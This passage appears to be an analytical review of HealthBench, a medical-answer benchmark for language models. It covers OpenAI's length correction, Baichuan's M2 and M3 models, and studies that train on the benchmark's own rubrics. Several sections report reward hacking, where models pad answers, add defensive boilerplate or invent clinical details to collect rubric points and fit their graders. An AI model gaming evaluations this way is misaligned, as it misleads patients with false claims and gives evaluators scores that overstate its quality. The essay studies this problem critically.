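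Between March and April, GPT-5.2's raw score fell from 63.3 to 60.7, although its answers were only 31 characters shorter, a difference worth 0.2 points under the length formula. If the model didn't change, the new implementation lowered its score by about 2.4 points. A similar effect could explain much of GPT-5's first drop. In any case, it would be a mistake to treat the difference between a launch score in a 2025 card and an adjusted score in a 2026 card as a decline in the model.

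### More claims, and more chances to be wrong

Longer answers also risk more errors, since each additional claim may be false, and HealthBench only partly measures this risk. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations, not limited to health, in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer.

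The arithmetic is plausible. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, but if each old answer makes ten claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of answers contain at least one error. One way to read OpenAI's figure is that the error rate per claim fell by 23%, which in this example would take it to 3.85%. With ten claims per answer, the share of answers with an error would then fall to 32%. With twelve or thirteen claims, it would be about 39%, nearly as high as before. A patient who acts on an answer is exposed to all of its claims, so the 3% is closer to what matters to them.

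At the GPT-5 launch, the pattern had been the other way round, though on a different set of conversations.

Even the small improvement may be overstated. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi points out that a test built from older models' failures should slightly favour any new model, and doubts that the figures show a general improvement. This is regression to the mean again, because an earlier model failed some of those conversations by bad luck, and a new model of equal quality would get some of them right.

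The length correction counts characters, not claims, so it won't necessarily catch answers that gain points by packing in more claims. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 before the correction, with answers only 38 characters longer. It may have given better advice or fit more claims into about the same space, and a rubric rewards both.

### Whether one slope fits every answer

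GPT-5.4 offers a rough test of the correction because it has two reported results. In March its answers averaged 3,311 characters and it scored 62.6. In April, under the same name, its answers averaged 2,275 characters and it scored 55.7. OpenAI doesn't explain why the answers became a third shorter, but a later version of the model or a different verbosity setting could be responsible. A good correction should make the two results agree. Applying April's formula to March's figures gives 54.8, close to the corrected score of 54.0 that OpenAI reported in April.

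This agreement may be misleading, however, because length may not explain all of GPT-5.4's 6.9-point drop. If the new implementation lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.4 points, as it seems to have done with GPT-5.2, then only about 4.5 points were due to length. That is 2.2 points per 500 characters, about a quarter less than OpenAI's rate. This is a crude estimate from two models, but at that rate GPT-5.1 would be tied with GPT-5.4 for last place instead of three points behind it.

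There is also no reason to expect scores to rise with length in a straight line. The first few hundred characters of an answer usually contain the most important advice, and later paragraphs add the remaining points. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system that combines several models, contains some evidence of this from HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 had 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 had 0.71. These answers were to different questions, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of length. But if returns do diminish like this, OpenAI's linear correction subtracts too much from the score of a model like GPT-5.1, whose answers are far above the reference length, and adds too little to the score of a very terse one.

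Applying the slope to other companies' models creates a bigger difficulty. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, does this for HealthBench Hard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same raw score, 38.29 and 38.59. After the correction they are about nine points apart, at 31.97 and 41.21, because Claude's answers were about 1,100 characters longer. KMed-31B's own answers averaged about 4,100 characters, so the correction lowers its score by about 16 points.

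This comparison is fair only if Claude and KMed-31B gain as much from extra text as OpenAI's models do, and they may not. A model that uses its extra characters for examples and explanations will meet fewer additional criteria than one that uses them for more warnings, but the correction subtracts the same number of points from both. The slope may also depend on the grader and the rest of the set-up, because a lenient grader will find more to credit in a long answer. The set-up behind the KMed-31B figures clearly differed from OpenAI's in some way, since OpenAI's own raw score for GPT-5.6 Sol on Hard was 31.1, at about the same answer length.

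*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) corrects for length more carefully. It fits a slope to results from models run on its own test under several verbosity conditions, instead of using OpenAI's slope. It also keeps the score of any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, however short the answer is, whereas OpenAI's formula gives brief answers a bonus even when they are dangerous.

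Even a perfectly estimated slope would remove some points that a model deserves. When OpenAI increased verbosity and the score rose, some of the added sentences were padding that happened to match a criterion, while others contained information the user needed, and the slope doesn't distinguish between them. It also treats all conversations alike, although a clinician who wants a full discharge summary needs more than 2,000 characters and someone with crushing chest pain needs far fewer. The adjusted score is best read as an estimate of how models would compare if their answers were equally long. This comparison is fairer than one based on raw scores, but it doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

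### The bonus for short answers

The correction was designed for long answers, but it mostly raises the scores of OpenAI's newer models. Their results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, August update *GPT-5.6* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (all 2026). Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6. The August versions replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chats.

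| Model | HealthBench, raw | Characters | HealthBench, adjusted | Hard, raw | Characters | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 | 21.3 | 1,794 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 31.1 | 1,751 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July) | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 34.3 | 2,199 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 1,923 | 32.0 |
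| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 | 27.1 | 1,450 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 50.7 | 1,567 | 53.3 | 24.9 | 1,523 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 |

On Consensus, all of these models have adjusted scores between 94.7 and 95.5.

The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the full test before the length correction and half a point higher after it. OpenAI reasonably calls this flat and now believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and that the remaining differences in their scores are therefore weak evidence of quality.

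GPT-6 Astra is the first model in the series to beat GPT-5's length-adjusted scores, by 0.6 points on the full test and 1.9 on Hard. These figures date from 22 September, when OpenAI corrected a misconfigured run. Astra's raw scores are 6.2 and 7.4 points lower than GPT-5's, so its lead comes entirely from the length adjustment. The lead on Hard would disappear if the true penalty were 3.1 points per 500 characters instead of 3.92, and the lead on the full test would disappear at 2.7 instead of 2.99. The full-test lead is also no larger than the sampling noise. These two tests can't establish that Astra gives better health answers than GPT-5, though it may well do so.

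The evidence of improvement is stronger for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, at least compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. About two thirds of its 3.6-point gain on the full test comes from the correction for answer length. But its raw score also rose, even though its answers were about 400 characters shorter, and on Hard the raw gain was 5.8 points. A model that meets more criteria in shorter answers has improved on this test under any sensible length penalty. OpenAI also found that the new model's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions.

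Developers could still train models for brevity itself. Taken literally, the published formula gives a model that returns blank replies and meets no criteria 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on Hard, the latter about twice o1's raw score. Nobody would release such a model, but a developer choosing between two versions with equal raw scores now has a reason to pick the shorter one, just as raw scores gave developers reasons to prefer fuller answers. Leaving out a follow-up question that no physician wrote a criterion for will raise a model's adjusted score.

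MDIA's developers openly optimised for the length penalty. They told their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never drug doses, thresholds or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score rose. Readers probably benefited from losing the filler. But the developers describe the purpose as keeping the "rubric-scoring anchors", meaning the content that earns points, and a system built this way will keep whatever the rubric rewards, whether or not the reader needs it.

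It's unclear whether OpenAI has done anything similar. OpenAI says its prompts don't give models the details of the length penalty, which rules out the method MDIA's developers used, but it doesn't say whether it uses the adjusted score in training or in choosing which version to release. On the full test, its flagship models' average answer fell from 4,222 characters for GPT-5.1 to 1,760 for GPT-6 Astra. Most of that decline came before the July models, though, and GPT-5.3 Instant was already averaging 1,724 characters when OpenAI first tested it under the new rule. People also complain about chatbots that write too much, so OpenAI had reason to shorten the answers even without a benchmark.

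## Baichuan-M2 and other open medical models

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trains its models for health, but some of its competitors have disclosed much more. The Chinese company Baichuan is the most useful example, because its researchers described one medical model in detail and, five months later, explained what had gone wrong with it.

In September 2025, four months after HealthBench's release, *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) reported that the model of the same name scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard. Only GPT-5 had scored higher (46.2). On the full test, Baichuan-M2 also beat o3 and gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download the model, and its 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are few enough that a compressed copy fits on a single gaming graphics card.

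### How Baichuan trained M2

The Baichuan-M2 team started from Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, and trained it further on medical textbooks, treatment guidelines, drug databases and anonymised patient records. They then trained it on two million example answers, about a fifth of them medical, and finally used reinforcement learning in three stages.

In the first stage, M2 was trained on problems with a single correct answer, which a program can check without a rubric. The team reports that this clearly improved diagnosis and treatment planning in complex cases and scores on two hard exam-style tests, but helped less with plain medical knowledge questions.

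The second stage used rubric rewards. M2 answered open-ended questions about treatment plans, medication and the like, and a language model graded the answers. This takes far more rubrics than doctors can write by hand, so the team built a model to write them:

1. Medical experts listed the qualities to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy and empathy.
2. A language model drafted candidate criteria for a set of cases.
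3. Baichuan's clinicians picked the criteria that suited each case and gave each one a whole-number weight from −10 to 10.
4. Language models expanded these examples into a larger collection, on which the team trained the rubric generator.

The team compared the generator's rubrics with clinicians' choices on 100 cases and found 92.7% agreement. But two criteria counted as agreeing if they addressed the same quality, so a generated criterion with the wrong dose could apparently still match one with the right dose.

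The grader tended to mark negative criteria, such as "recommends an unsafe drug", as met when the reply was good rather than when it had the fault described. The team fixed this by writing separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

In the third stage, M2 trained with a patient simulator. Each simulated patient has a medical history from a real record, a personality type and a social background (a patient with little money may resist an expensive treatment). One part of the simulator answers in character, another checks the answers against the record to keep the patient from inventing symptoms or revealing too much, and a third determines when the conversation ends. After each exchange, the system took a piece of the conversation, the generator wrote a rubric for that moment, and M2 received a reward for its next reply.

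The team noticed that rubric rewards made M2 try to "cover everything", and added a bonus for short replies:

bonus = 4 ÷ √(length in tokens)

A token is a word or part of one. The length appears to include the model's reasoning. Under the published formula, a reply gets the bonus only if its rubric score is above the bottom fifth of its group and the group as a whole is good enough. The team reports that replies became shorter while scores kept rising.

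Like OpenAI's length correction, the bonus does little to discourage speculative additions. Adding a 100-token paragraph to a 1,600-token reply lowers the reward by about 0.003, while meeting even the three-point criterion in the ibuprofen example would raise it by about 0.10.

### How close the training was to the test

M2's training task has almost the same form as HealthBench. In both, the model writes the next reply in a conversation, and a language model grades it against weighted criteria for that conversation.

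The content overlaps too. All five HealthBench categories, including completeness and instruction following, have close counterparts in the Baichuan team's list of qualities for its synthetic questions. Some overlap is natural because both groups asked doctors what a good answer needs. Baichuan also graded qualities that have no HealthBench category of their own, such as medical ethics and citing evidence.

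The team used HealthBench to guide at least some of the development. It measured the effect of the length bonus with a random subset of the benchmark, presumably before it had settled on a training method. It doesn't say whether the final score excludes that subset.

The Baichuan-M2 team doesn't say whether it kept HealthBench out of the training data. It removed duplicates from its questions and used outside open-source datasets, but doesn't mention checking either against HealthBench. There is no sign that M2 trained on the test conversations, and training on such a similar task could explain a large gain without any leak.

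Baichuan's researchers print the full replies of M2 and gpt-oss-120b to one question from HealthBench Hard. An obstetrics resident asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 to 20 units. M2 recommends 18 units and new measurements within three days, which answers the question, but its reply is well over 500 words long and also covers ketone tests, an injection at 3 a.m., insulin pumps, screening for pre-eclampsia and a consultation with an anaesthetist about the birth. The gpt-oss-120b reply is even longer and has a warning about low blood sugar in its first sentence, yet the researchers consider it worse, partly because it "failed to consider" that danger.

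M2's strongest results on HealthBench fit this style. The team says that M2 ranked first in categories including completeness (67.2), communication (68.6) and context awareness (48.0), but doesn't list accuracy among them. M2 beat most closed models on HealthBench Hard but was only about level with them on the agreed behaviours in HealthBench Consensus.

Baichuan also asked medical experts to compare M2 with gpt-oss-120b on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. The experts preferred M2 for communication in 67% of evaluations, for diagnosis in 43%, for treatment in 37% and for safety in 34%. The rest include ties, and the experts preferred M2 more often than gpt-oss-120b on all four. M2's advantage was largest in readability and structure and smallest where mistakes would hurt a patient. The team attributes part of the advantage to M2's closer fit with Chinese guidelines, which is unrelated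 to rubrics.

### Shanzhi-M1

Two months later, a second Chinese company reported higher scores with a model of the same size. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Shanzhi-M1, which was trained from Qwen3-32B and scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on HealthBench Hard. The paper reports gains over the base model of 45% and 85%, which implies that Qwen3-32B scored about 43 and 24.

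MR-RML uses rubrics less directly than Baichuan's method does. A language model writes questions for many combinations of quality, clinical situation and medical specialty, along with a rubric for each question. The team then collects good answers, mediocre answers and answers with deliberate errors, such as a wrong dose, and a strong language model scores them against the rubric. The team uses these scored answers to train a separate reward model.

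The reward model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. For each quality, such as safety, the question and a description of that quality define a direction. Training pushes better answers further along that direction and closer to the line itself:

loss = α × (error in ranking answers along the line) + (1 − α) × (error in ranking their distance from it)

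Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. During reinforcement learning, the reward model rates each reply on every quality and adds up the ratings, without a checklist specific to the question. This should make it harder for Shanzhi-M1 to collect points item by item. But the reward model learned its preferences from rubric scores, so it may have learned to rate fuller answers higher.

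Jin and colleagues state that all their training data are distinct from HealthBench, but they don't explain how they checked. If they are right, contamination didn't raise Shanzhi-M1's score, which makes the model better evidence than M2 that training on other material can raise it. Shanzhi-M1 may still have learned to give the kind of answer that HealthBench rewards.

In fact the two models score much alike where both teams report figures:

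| Part of HealthBench | Baichuan-M2 | Shanzhi-M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Communication | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Global health | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Context seeking | 55.8 | 58.5 |
| Context awareness | 48.0 | 52.4 |

Two companies trained models with different questions and rewards but got nearly the same profile of scores. This suggests that rubric-based training raises these scores fairly reliably, even when the details differ.

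Jin and colleagues tested Shanzhi-M1 only on HealthBench, so readers cannot tell whether it is a better medical model. They report no exam results, answer lengths or error rates, and list broader testing as future work.

### Baichuan's criticism of its own method

In *Baichuan-M3* (February 2026), Dou, Yang and colleagues wrote that the method behind M2 is "highly susceptible" to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at the task. They had seen wordiness, defensive boilerplate and invented details. They blame rubrics written from the question alone, which are predictable enough for a model to exploit. Once M2 had met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which increased the risk of false statements.

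Like M2, Baichuan's new model, M3, is free to download, but it is much larger, with 235 billion parameters. The team also changed the reward. A language model now looks for flaws in replies that scored well and drafts new criteria to penalize those flaws, which human experts then approve. The system drops a criterion once M3 stops violating it.

The second change is a fact checker. It splits a reply into single claims, searches medical sources for each, and labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Refuted and uncertain claims lower the reward, but only in replies that already do well on the rubric. The penalty reaches full strength at a rubric score of about 0.95 and is close to zero below 0.75, so a mediocre reply can contain false claims in training and lose almost no reward. The team chose this design to keep the model from learning to say very little.

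The team then checked the claims that several models made in their HealthBench replies:

| Model | HealthBench | Claims refuted (%) | Claims uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73 | 5.43 |
| M3 without the fact penalty | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 |

Adding the fact penalty to M3 cut its share of refuted claims almost in half and lowered its HealthBench score by 1.1 points. A developer choosing between the two versions by HealthBench alone would have released the one with more false claims. M2 scored only 3.2 points below GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, although its claims were more than twice as likely to be false.

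A separate experiment shows the same pattern during training, with the rubric reward raising the HealthBench score while making the model less truthful. The team trained one intermediate version of M3 with different rewards. With the rubric reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 68, the highest of all the runs, while the hallucination rate (in which uncertain claims count half) rose to about 8%. With the fact penalty added, the score was about 66.5 and the rate fell to about 3.5%.

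M3's low error rate deserves some caution. Baichuan measured it with a more careful run of the same fact checker that had supplied the training reward, so M3, unlike GPT-5.2, had been trained for this measure. Baichuan also warns that a model can lower its error rate by padding replies with safe statements, and M3's training reward corrects for that. But the published rates are simply the share of all claims that were wrong, and Baichuan does not report how many claims each reply contained.

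Baichuan also used HealthBench in designing M3. The team compared two ways of merging specialist models into one. The method it adopted scored 5.3 points higher than the other on HealthBench Hard and 0.2 points lower on ScanBench, Baichuan's own test of simulated consultations.

### Results on other tests

*Medmarks* provides the best outside check, because it ran M2 and M3 on the same tests as many general models. It reports win rates, roughly how often a model outscores the others, averaged over tests. One set of 19 tests has checkable answers and no rubrics, and most of these are multiple-choice exams. The other set is open-ended, with language models as judges. It includes HealthBench itself, as well as tests such as diagnosing patients from case reports and answering consumers' questions about medicines. Win rates are comparable within a column of this table but not between columns,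 because *Medmarks* ran fewer models on the open-ended set.

| Model | Checkable answers | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking (M3's base model) | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 0.624 | 0.639 |

M3 did no better than its base model on checkable answers but clearly better on open-ended ones. M2 shows the same pattern beside a general Qwen model of similar size. (M2 does beat its real predecessor, Qwen2.5-32B, by 0.552 to 0.500 on checkable answers, but Qwen2.5 doesn't reason before answering, so the gain may come from reasoning and not from medical training.)

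The leads Baichuan reported on HealthBench also disappear. M2 scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench but far below it across the open-ended tests. M3 beat GPT-5.2 on HealthBench by 1.8 points in Baichuan's run, but here it trails GPT-5.2 set to a lower effort. Different graders could explain a small reversal, but these gaps are wide. Baichuan's models seem to do better on HealthBench than their general ability to answer medical questions would predict.

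There is less evidence on other open models. Baichuan's researchers report a HealthBench Hard score of 39.6 for Ant Group's AntAngelMed. *Medmarks* has two sets of results for the model on questions with checkable answers. AntAngelMed scores 0.552 against its base model's 0.517 in one set, but the two are nearly tied in the other (0.489 and 0.487), so the size of any gain is unclear.

Google's MedGemma-27B shows almost the reverse pattern from M3. It beats its base model on questions with checkable answers, by 0.502 to 0.461, yet *MedPsy* (2026) reports that a medical model with only 1.7 billion parameters outscored it on both HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. The smaller model led under three different graders, so its advantage isn't specific to one of them. But all three graders used the same rubrics, so their agreement can't show whether the smaller model gives better advice or only covers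 more criteria.

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2026) report in *Baichuan-M4* that Baichuan's latest model beat GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points on Hard, the largest claimed lead of all. They put its hallucination rate at 3.3%. They don't mention releasing the weights, so M4 may not be an open model. They trained M4 to shorten its private reasoning to a sixth of its former length but left its answers to users uncompressed, and they don't publish answer lengths. Under OpenAI's length correction, about 2,000 extra characters per answer would cancel the lead. GPT-5.5 averaged 2,289 characters on Hard in OpenAI's test, so M4's answers would have to average about 4,300, only slightly longer than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI's correction may not suit M4, but the lead is hard to interpret without the answer lengths.

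### Better consultations or fuller answers

Rubric training probably taught these models something useful. M2 practised on patients who didn't volunteer everything, so it had to learn to ask questions. HealthBench rewards this, unlike multiple-choice exams, so a model that had become better at consultations might well show a large gain on HealthBench and none on exams. M3's improvements over M2 were largest in context seeking and context awareness, as we would expect if training had improved these skills. M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning in *Baichuan-M3*'s simulated consultations, 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 above experienced hospital doctors. It also came first on final diagnosis, which the team scored against standard disease codes rather than a list of things to mention.

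But Baichuan built that test around the same steps as M3's training, and the questioning score again measures coverage, over an average of 29 checklist items per case, so a doctor who asks eight well-chosen questions will do badly. In an early version of the training, Baichuan found that rewarding whole consultations steadily raised the rubric score but also made the model ask more redundant questions. It had to add penalties for individual steps to stop the redundant questions.

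The evidence suggests that answer style accounts for a large part of M2's gain. Baichuan described the problem itself, M2's claims were false more often than its HealthBench score would suggest, and its lead over gpt-oss-120b didn't hold up on a wider set of tests. The evidence for real improvement is stronger for M3, mainly because Baichuan stopped relying on rubrics alone.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of M2 just before and just after its rubric stages. If M2 became more skilled, most of its gain should remain when both versions are limited to 2,000 characters per answer, and doctors who haven't seen a rubric should prefer the later version's answers. The number of false claims per answer, rather than the share of claims that are false, shouldn't rise. If M2 mainly learned to write fuller answers, the length limit should remove much of the gain, and false claims per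 answer should go up. Outsiders can download the finished M2 but apparently not the earlier version, so only Baichuan can run this comparison.

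## Models trained on HealthBench's own conversations and criteria

Baichuan's researchers wrote their own questions and rubrics for M2, but other research teams openly train on HealthBench itself. Training on it is reasonable because few public datasets contain detailed criteria from physicians. Several of these teams also report the base model's score, which company announcements usually leave out, so we can see what the training changed.

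### Training on one part and testing on another

In March 2026, a team mostly from Amazon published *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. The team trained models on 4,000 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. An ordinary rubric reward adds up the scores on all the criteria for a conversation, but this team rewarded one kind of criterion at a time, starting with completeness, then accuracy and the rest. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.58 to 0.76, and the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.34 to about 0.7. Rewarding one kind at a time beat the ordinary reward by only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the gain came from training on HealthBench at all.

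In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), who work at Apple, trained on 2,000 conversations, used 500 to choose the best version of each model, and tested on 2,500. They kept HealthBench Hard out of the training set. In their method, the model writes a reply after seeing only the conversation, and a second copy of the model, which has the rubric in its instructions, goes through that reply token by token. Wherever the second copy gives a different token a higher probability, training moves the first copy towards that token. The model therefore gets feedback on every token instead of a single rubric-based reward for the whole reply.

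Both teams also trained models with an ordinary rubric reward for comparison:

| Study | Model | Before training | Ordinary rubric reward | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* | Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.696 | 0.716 |
| Bablani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.347 |
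| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.213 |

Both studies trained Llama-3.1-8B, but its score before training was more than twice as high in the Amazon study. Training with the ordinary rubric reward doubled the score there but lowered it in the Apple study. The graders differed (Qwen3-32B at Amazon, GPT-4.1 at Apple), and Apple used none of the hard conversations for training, so its test portion probably contained a disproportionate share of them. The version that Apple's researchers kept was trained on only 1,600 questions, while at least one of the Amazon experiments made 15 passes through its 4,000. A gain on HealthBench in one paper therefore can't be compared with a gain in another.

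The Amazon team used Qwen3-32B both to supply the rewards and to mark the test, but it also tried smaller graders in training. A small Qwen3-4B model trained with an equally small grader scored 0.85 with that grader but only 0.63 with Qwen3-32B. When Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards, the same model scored 0.69 with it. A developer who trusted each run's own grader would have picked the run that scored lowest with Qwen3-32B. Small graders may give every model higher scores, so the 0.22 gap may not come entirely from the model fitting its grader. The 0.69 also comes from the grader that supplied the rewards, and the team didn't check it with another.

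This problem is smaller for Apple's method because it uses no grader during training. GPT-4.1 was used only to help choose which version to keep. The gains of 0.046 to 0.078 are also well above the sampling noise, and length doesn't seem to explain them. For the smaller Qwen model, average reply lengths ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters across methods, and correcting for length did not change the methods' ranking. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed, so the models probably learned what to include in a health answer rather than new medical facts.

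On HealthBench Hard, the official score was zero for almost every version of these models, so Bablani and colleagues used a related score without the cut-off, which rose for all three models. On accuracy criteria alone, their method raised the scores of Qwen2.5-14B (from 0.106 to 0.156) and Llama (from 0 to 0.077) but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.043 to 0.038. The ordinary rubric reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Hard to 0.008, even though it raised the model's score on the main test. All of these accuracy scores are close to zero, so this drop may not mean much, but a developer who looked only at the main score would have missed it.

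Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, trained models on HealthBench conversations but based the reward on criteria other than HealthBench's. Their reward, RubricsTree, is a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no checks, from which a language model picks those that apply to each question. One physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed RubricsTree after reviewing about 4,000 questions from users of a health assistant. The team trained and tested three small Qwen models on user-facing conversations from HealthBench Consensus. Scores rose by 66.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 55.3% for the 1.7-billion and 40.3% for the 4-billion. These are relative gains, which tend to look largest for a model that starts with a low score.

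The Qwen models can't have gained simply by fitting HealthBench's exact criteria, because different people wrote the criteria for the reward and the test. They may still have learned a short list of habits, since both sets of criteria cover matters such as sending emergencies to hospital, and HealthBench Consensus scores only 34 behaviours. The Google team also raised scores on 362 HealthBench Hard questions by 18.6% to 66.4% without any training. It put the RubricsTree checks into the instructions of Gemini and GPT-5.4 models and let each model revise its answer once after feedback. Much of the gain came from the instructions alone.

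### Health-SCORE and shorter answers

Researchers at Optum, a US health company, tried to condense HealthBench's criteria into a short list that would work for new conversations too. *Health-SCORE* (January 2026) describes how they did it:

1. They started with physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health-data tasks, because the best models did worst on this theme.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, placed criteria with similar meanings close together, and a program sorted them into groups. For example, "doesn't invent a laboratory result" and "keeps to the patient's reported symptoms" belong to one group about not making things up.
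3. Experts corrected the groups and removed odd cases, which left 29 general criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments, about a tenth, and found 95% of them correct.
4. For each new conversation, a language model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is, from 1 to 5, and keeps the relevant ones. It keeps 11.5 on average, about as many as the physicians wrote.

During training, a reply gained one point for each good quality it showed and lost one for each fault, and the reward was the average. The researchers then tested the models on other health-data conversations, using the physicians' original criteria.

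Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 after this training, compared with 0.278 when the reward measured only whether a reply followed the user's instructions and 0.321 when GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria for every question. The theme has only 477 conversations for both training and testing, so the 0.024 lead over GPT-4.1's criteria could easily be noise. The paper describes the results as competitive with training on the physicians' criteria, which cost far more to produce.

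Choosing the relevant criteria was essential. Qwen3-8B scored only 0.051 when all 29 were applied to every conversation, probably because some of them suit only certain conversations. One criterion asks for a combination of treatments and another for the standard layout of a clinical note, so a model that tries to satisfy them all will recommend two drugs to people who may not need any.

Surprisingly, training with rubric rewards shortened the model's answers, so such rewards do not always lengthen them. The original model's answers averaged 683 tokens, compared with 364 after training with Health-SCORE and 425 after training on the physicians' own criteria.

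One of the 29 criteria penalises long or repetitive replies, which helps explain the 364 tokens but not the 425, because that model trained on the physicians' criteria instead. The type of task probably also matters. In one example, a user lists the facts of a child's ear infection and asks for a clinical note. The original Qwen3-32B added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. The trained model wrote a much shorter note from the facts it had and scored 0.82. When the task is to rearrange information the user supplied, any extra text is often made up, and a rubric can easily penalise it.

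In one *InfiMed-ORBIT* experiment, by contrast, the average reply of a model trained on ordinary consultations between patients and doctors grew from about 560 tokens early in training to 2,288 at the end. With every criterion removed that the model already met in at least a quarter of its attempts, the final average was 1,794 tokens, still about three times the early length. Whether a rubric reward lengthens answers therefore depends on the task and on what the criteria penalise. Optum's researchers also warn that a short answer can still exploit a rubric, for example with stock phrases or needless disclaimers.

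### What a random split can and cannot show

The Amazon and Apple studies show that training on a few thousand HealthBench conversations can raise a model's score on the rest. A model that improves on 1,000 conversations it never saw in training must have learned something that carries over to new questions, because it can't simply have memorised the answers.

A random split provides much weaker evidence about whether the model would improve on a different test, because the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both parts, the conversations cover the same topics, and in these studies the same grader marked every reply. Some criteria recur almost word for word.

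One HealthBench user takes blood pressure medication and asks whether a new herbal supplement might interact with it. The two criteria that *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* lists for this conversation, worth 5 and 4 points, mention neither herbs nor blood pressure. One requires safe, medically accepted advice that doesn't cause alarm. The other requires the reply to ask for any important missing information and nothing unimportant. Both would apply equally well to a question about a rash. If the training conversations include the same criteria, the model has already been trained to earn all nine points before it is tested on this question.

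Other conversations have criteria that are much harder to train for. In one, an emergency physician asks about recent changes to cardiac arrest guidelines, and the rubric gives points for the depth of chest compressions, the dose and timing of adrenaline, and the number of breaths per minute. Training on different conversations might teach a model to list more details, but it won't teach the model the right numbers.

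Consensus is the extreme case, since its 34 behaviours recur across 3,671 conversations. A random split will put nearly all of them in both the training and test sets. Many are worth learning, and a model that sends more emergencies to hospital has improved even if it learned this from HealthBench. But asking for missing information is useful only when something important is missing. If asking a question earns points in most test conversations, a model that always asks will score almost as well as one that asks only when it needs to.

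*InfiMed-ORBIT* measures this overlap most directly. It gave a language model examples from the 4,000 HealthBench conversations that are not in HealthBench Hard and had the model write similar rubrics for patient consultations from other datasets, then trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,000 of these consultations. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 7.0 to 27.5 on the 0–100 scale, as graded by GPT-4.1.

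To check for contamination, the researchers compared short runs of characters to find the closest match in HealthBench Hard for each of the other conversations, and did the same for the rubrics. Very few questions were near-duplicates, but many rubrics were highly similar, both between the two parts and within each one. The researchers conclude that their gain shows generalisation to new questions within a shared rubric framework, not to entirely new kinds of rubric.

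The breakdown of the score supports this cautious reading. Completeness, or how much of what physicians wanted the responses covered, rose from 0.8 to 38.1. Accuracy rose only from 24.1 to 31.8, and communication fell from 57.5 to 45.3.

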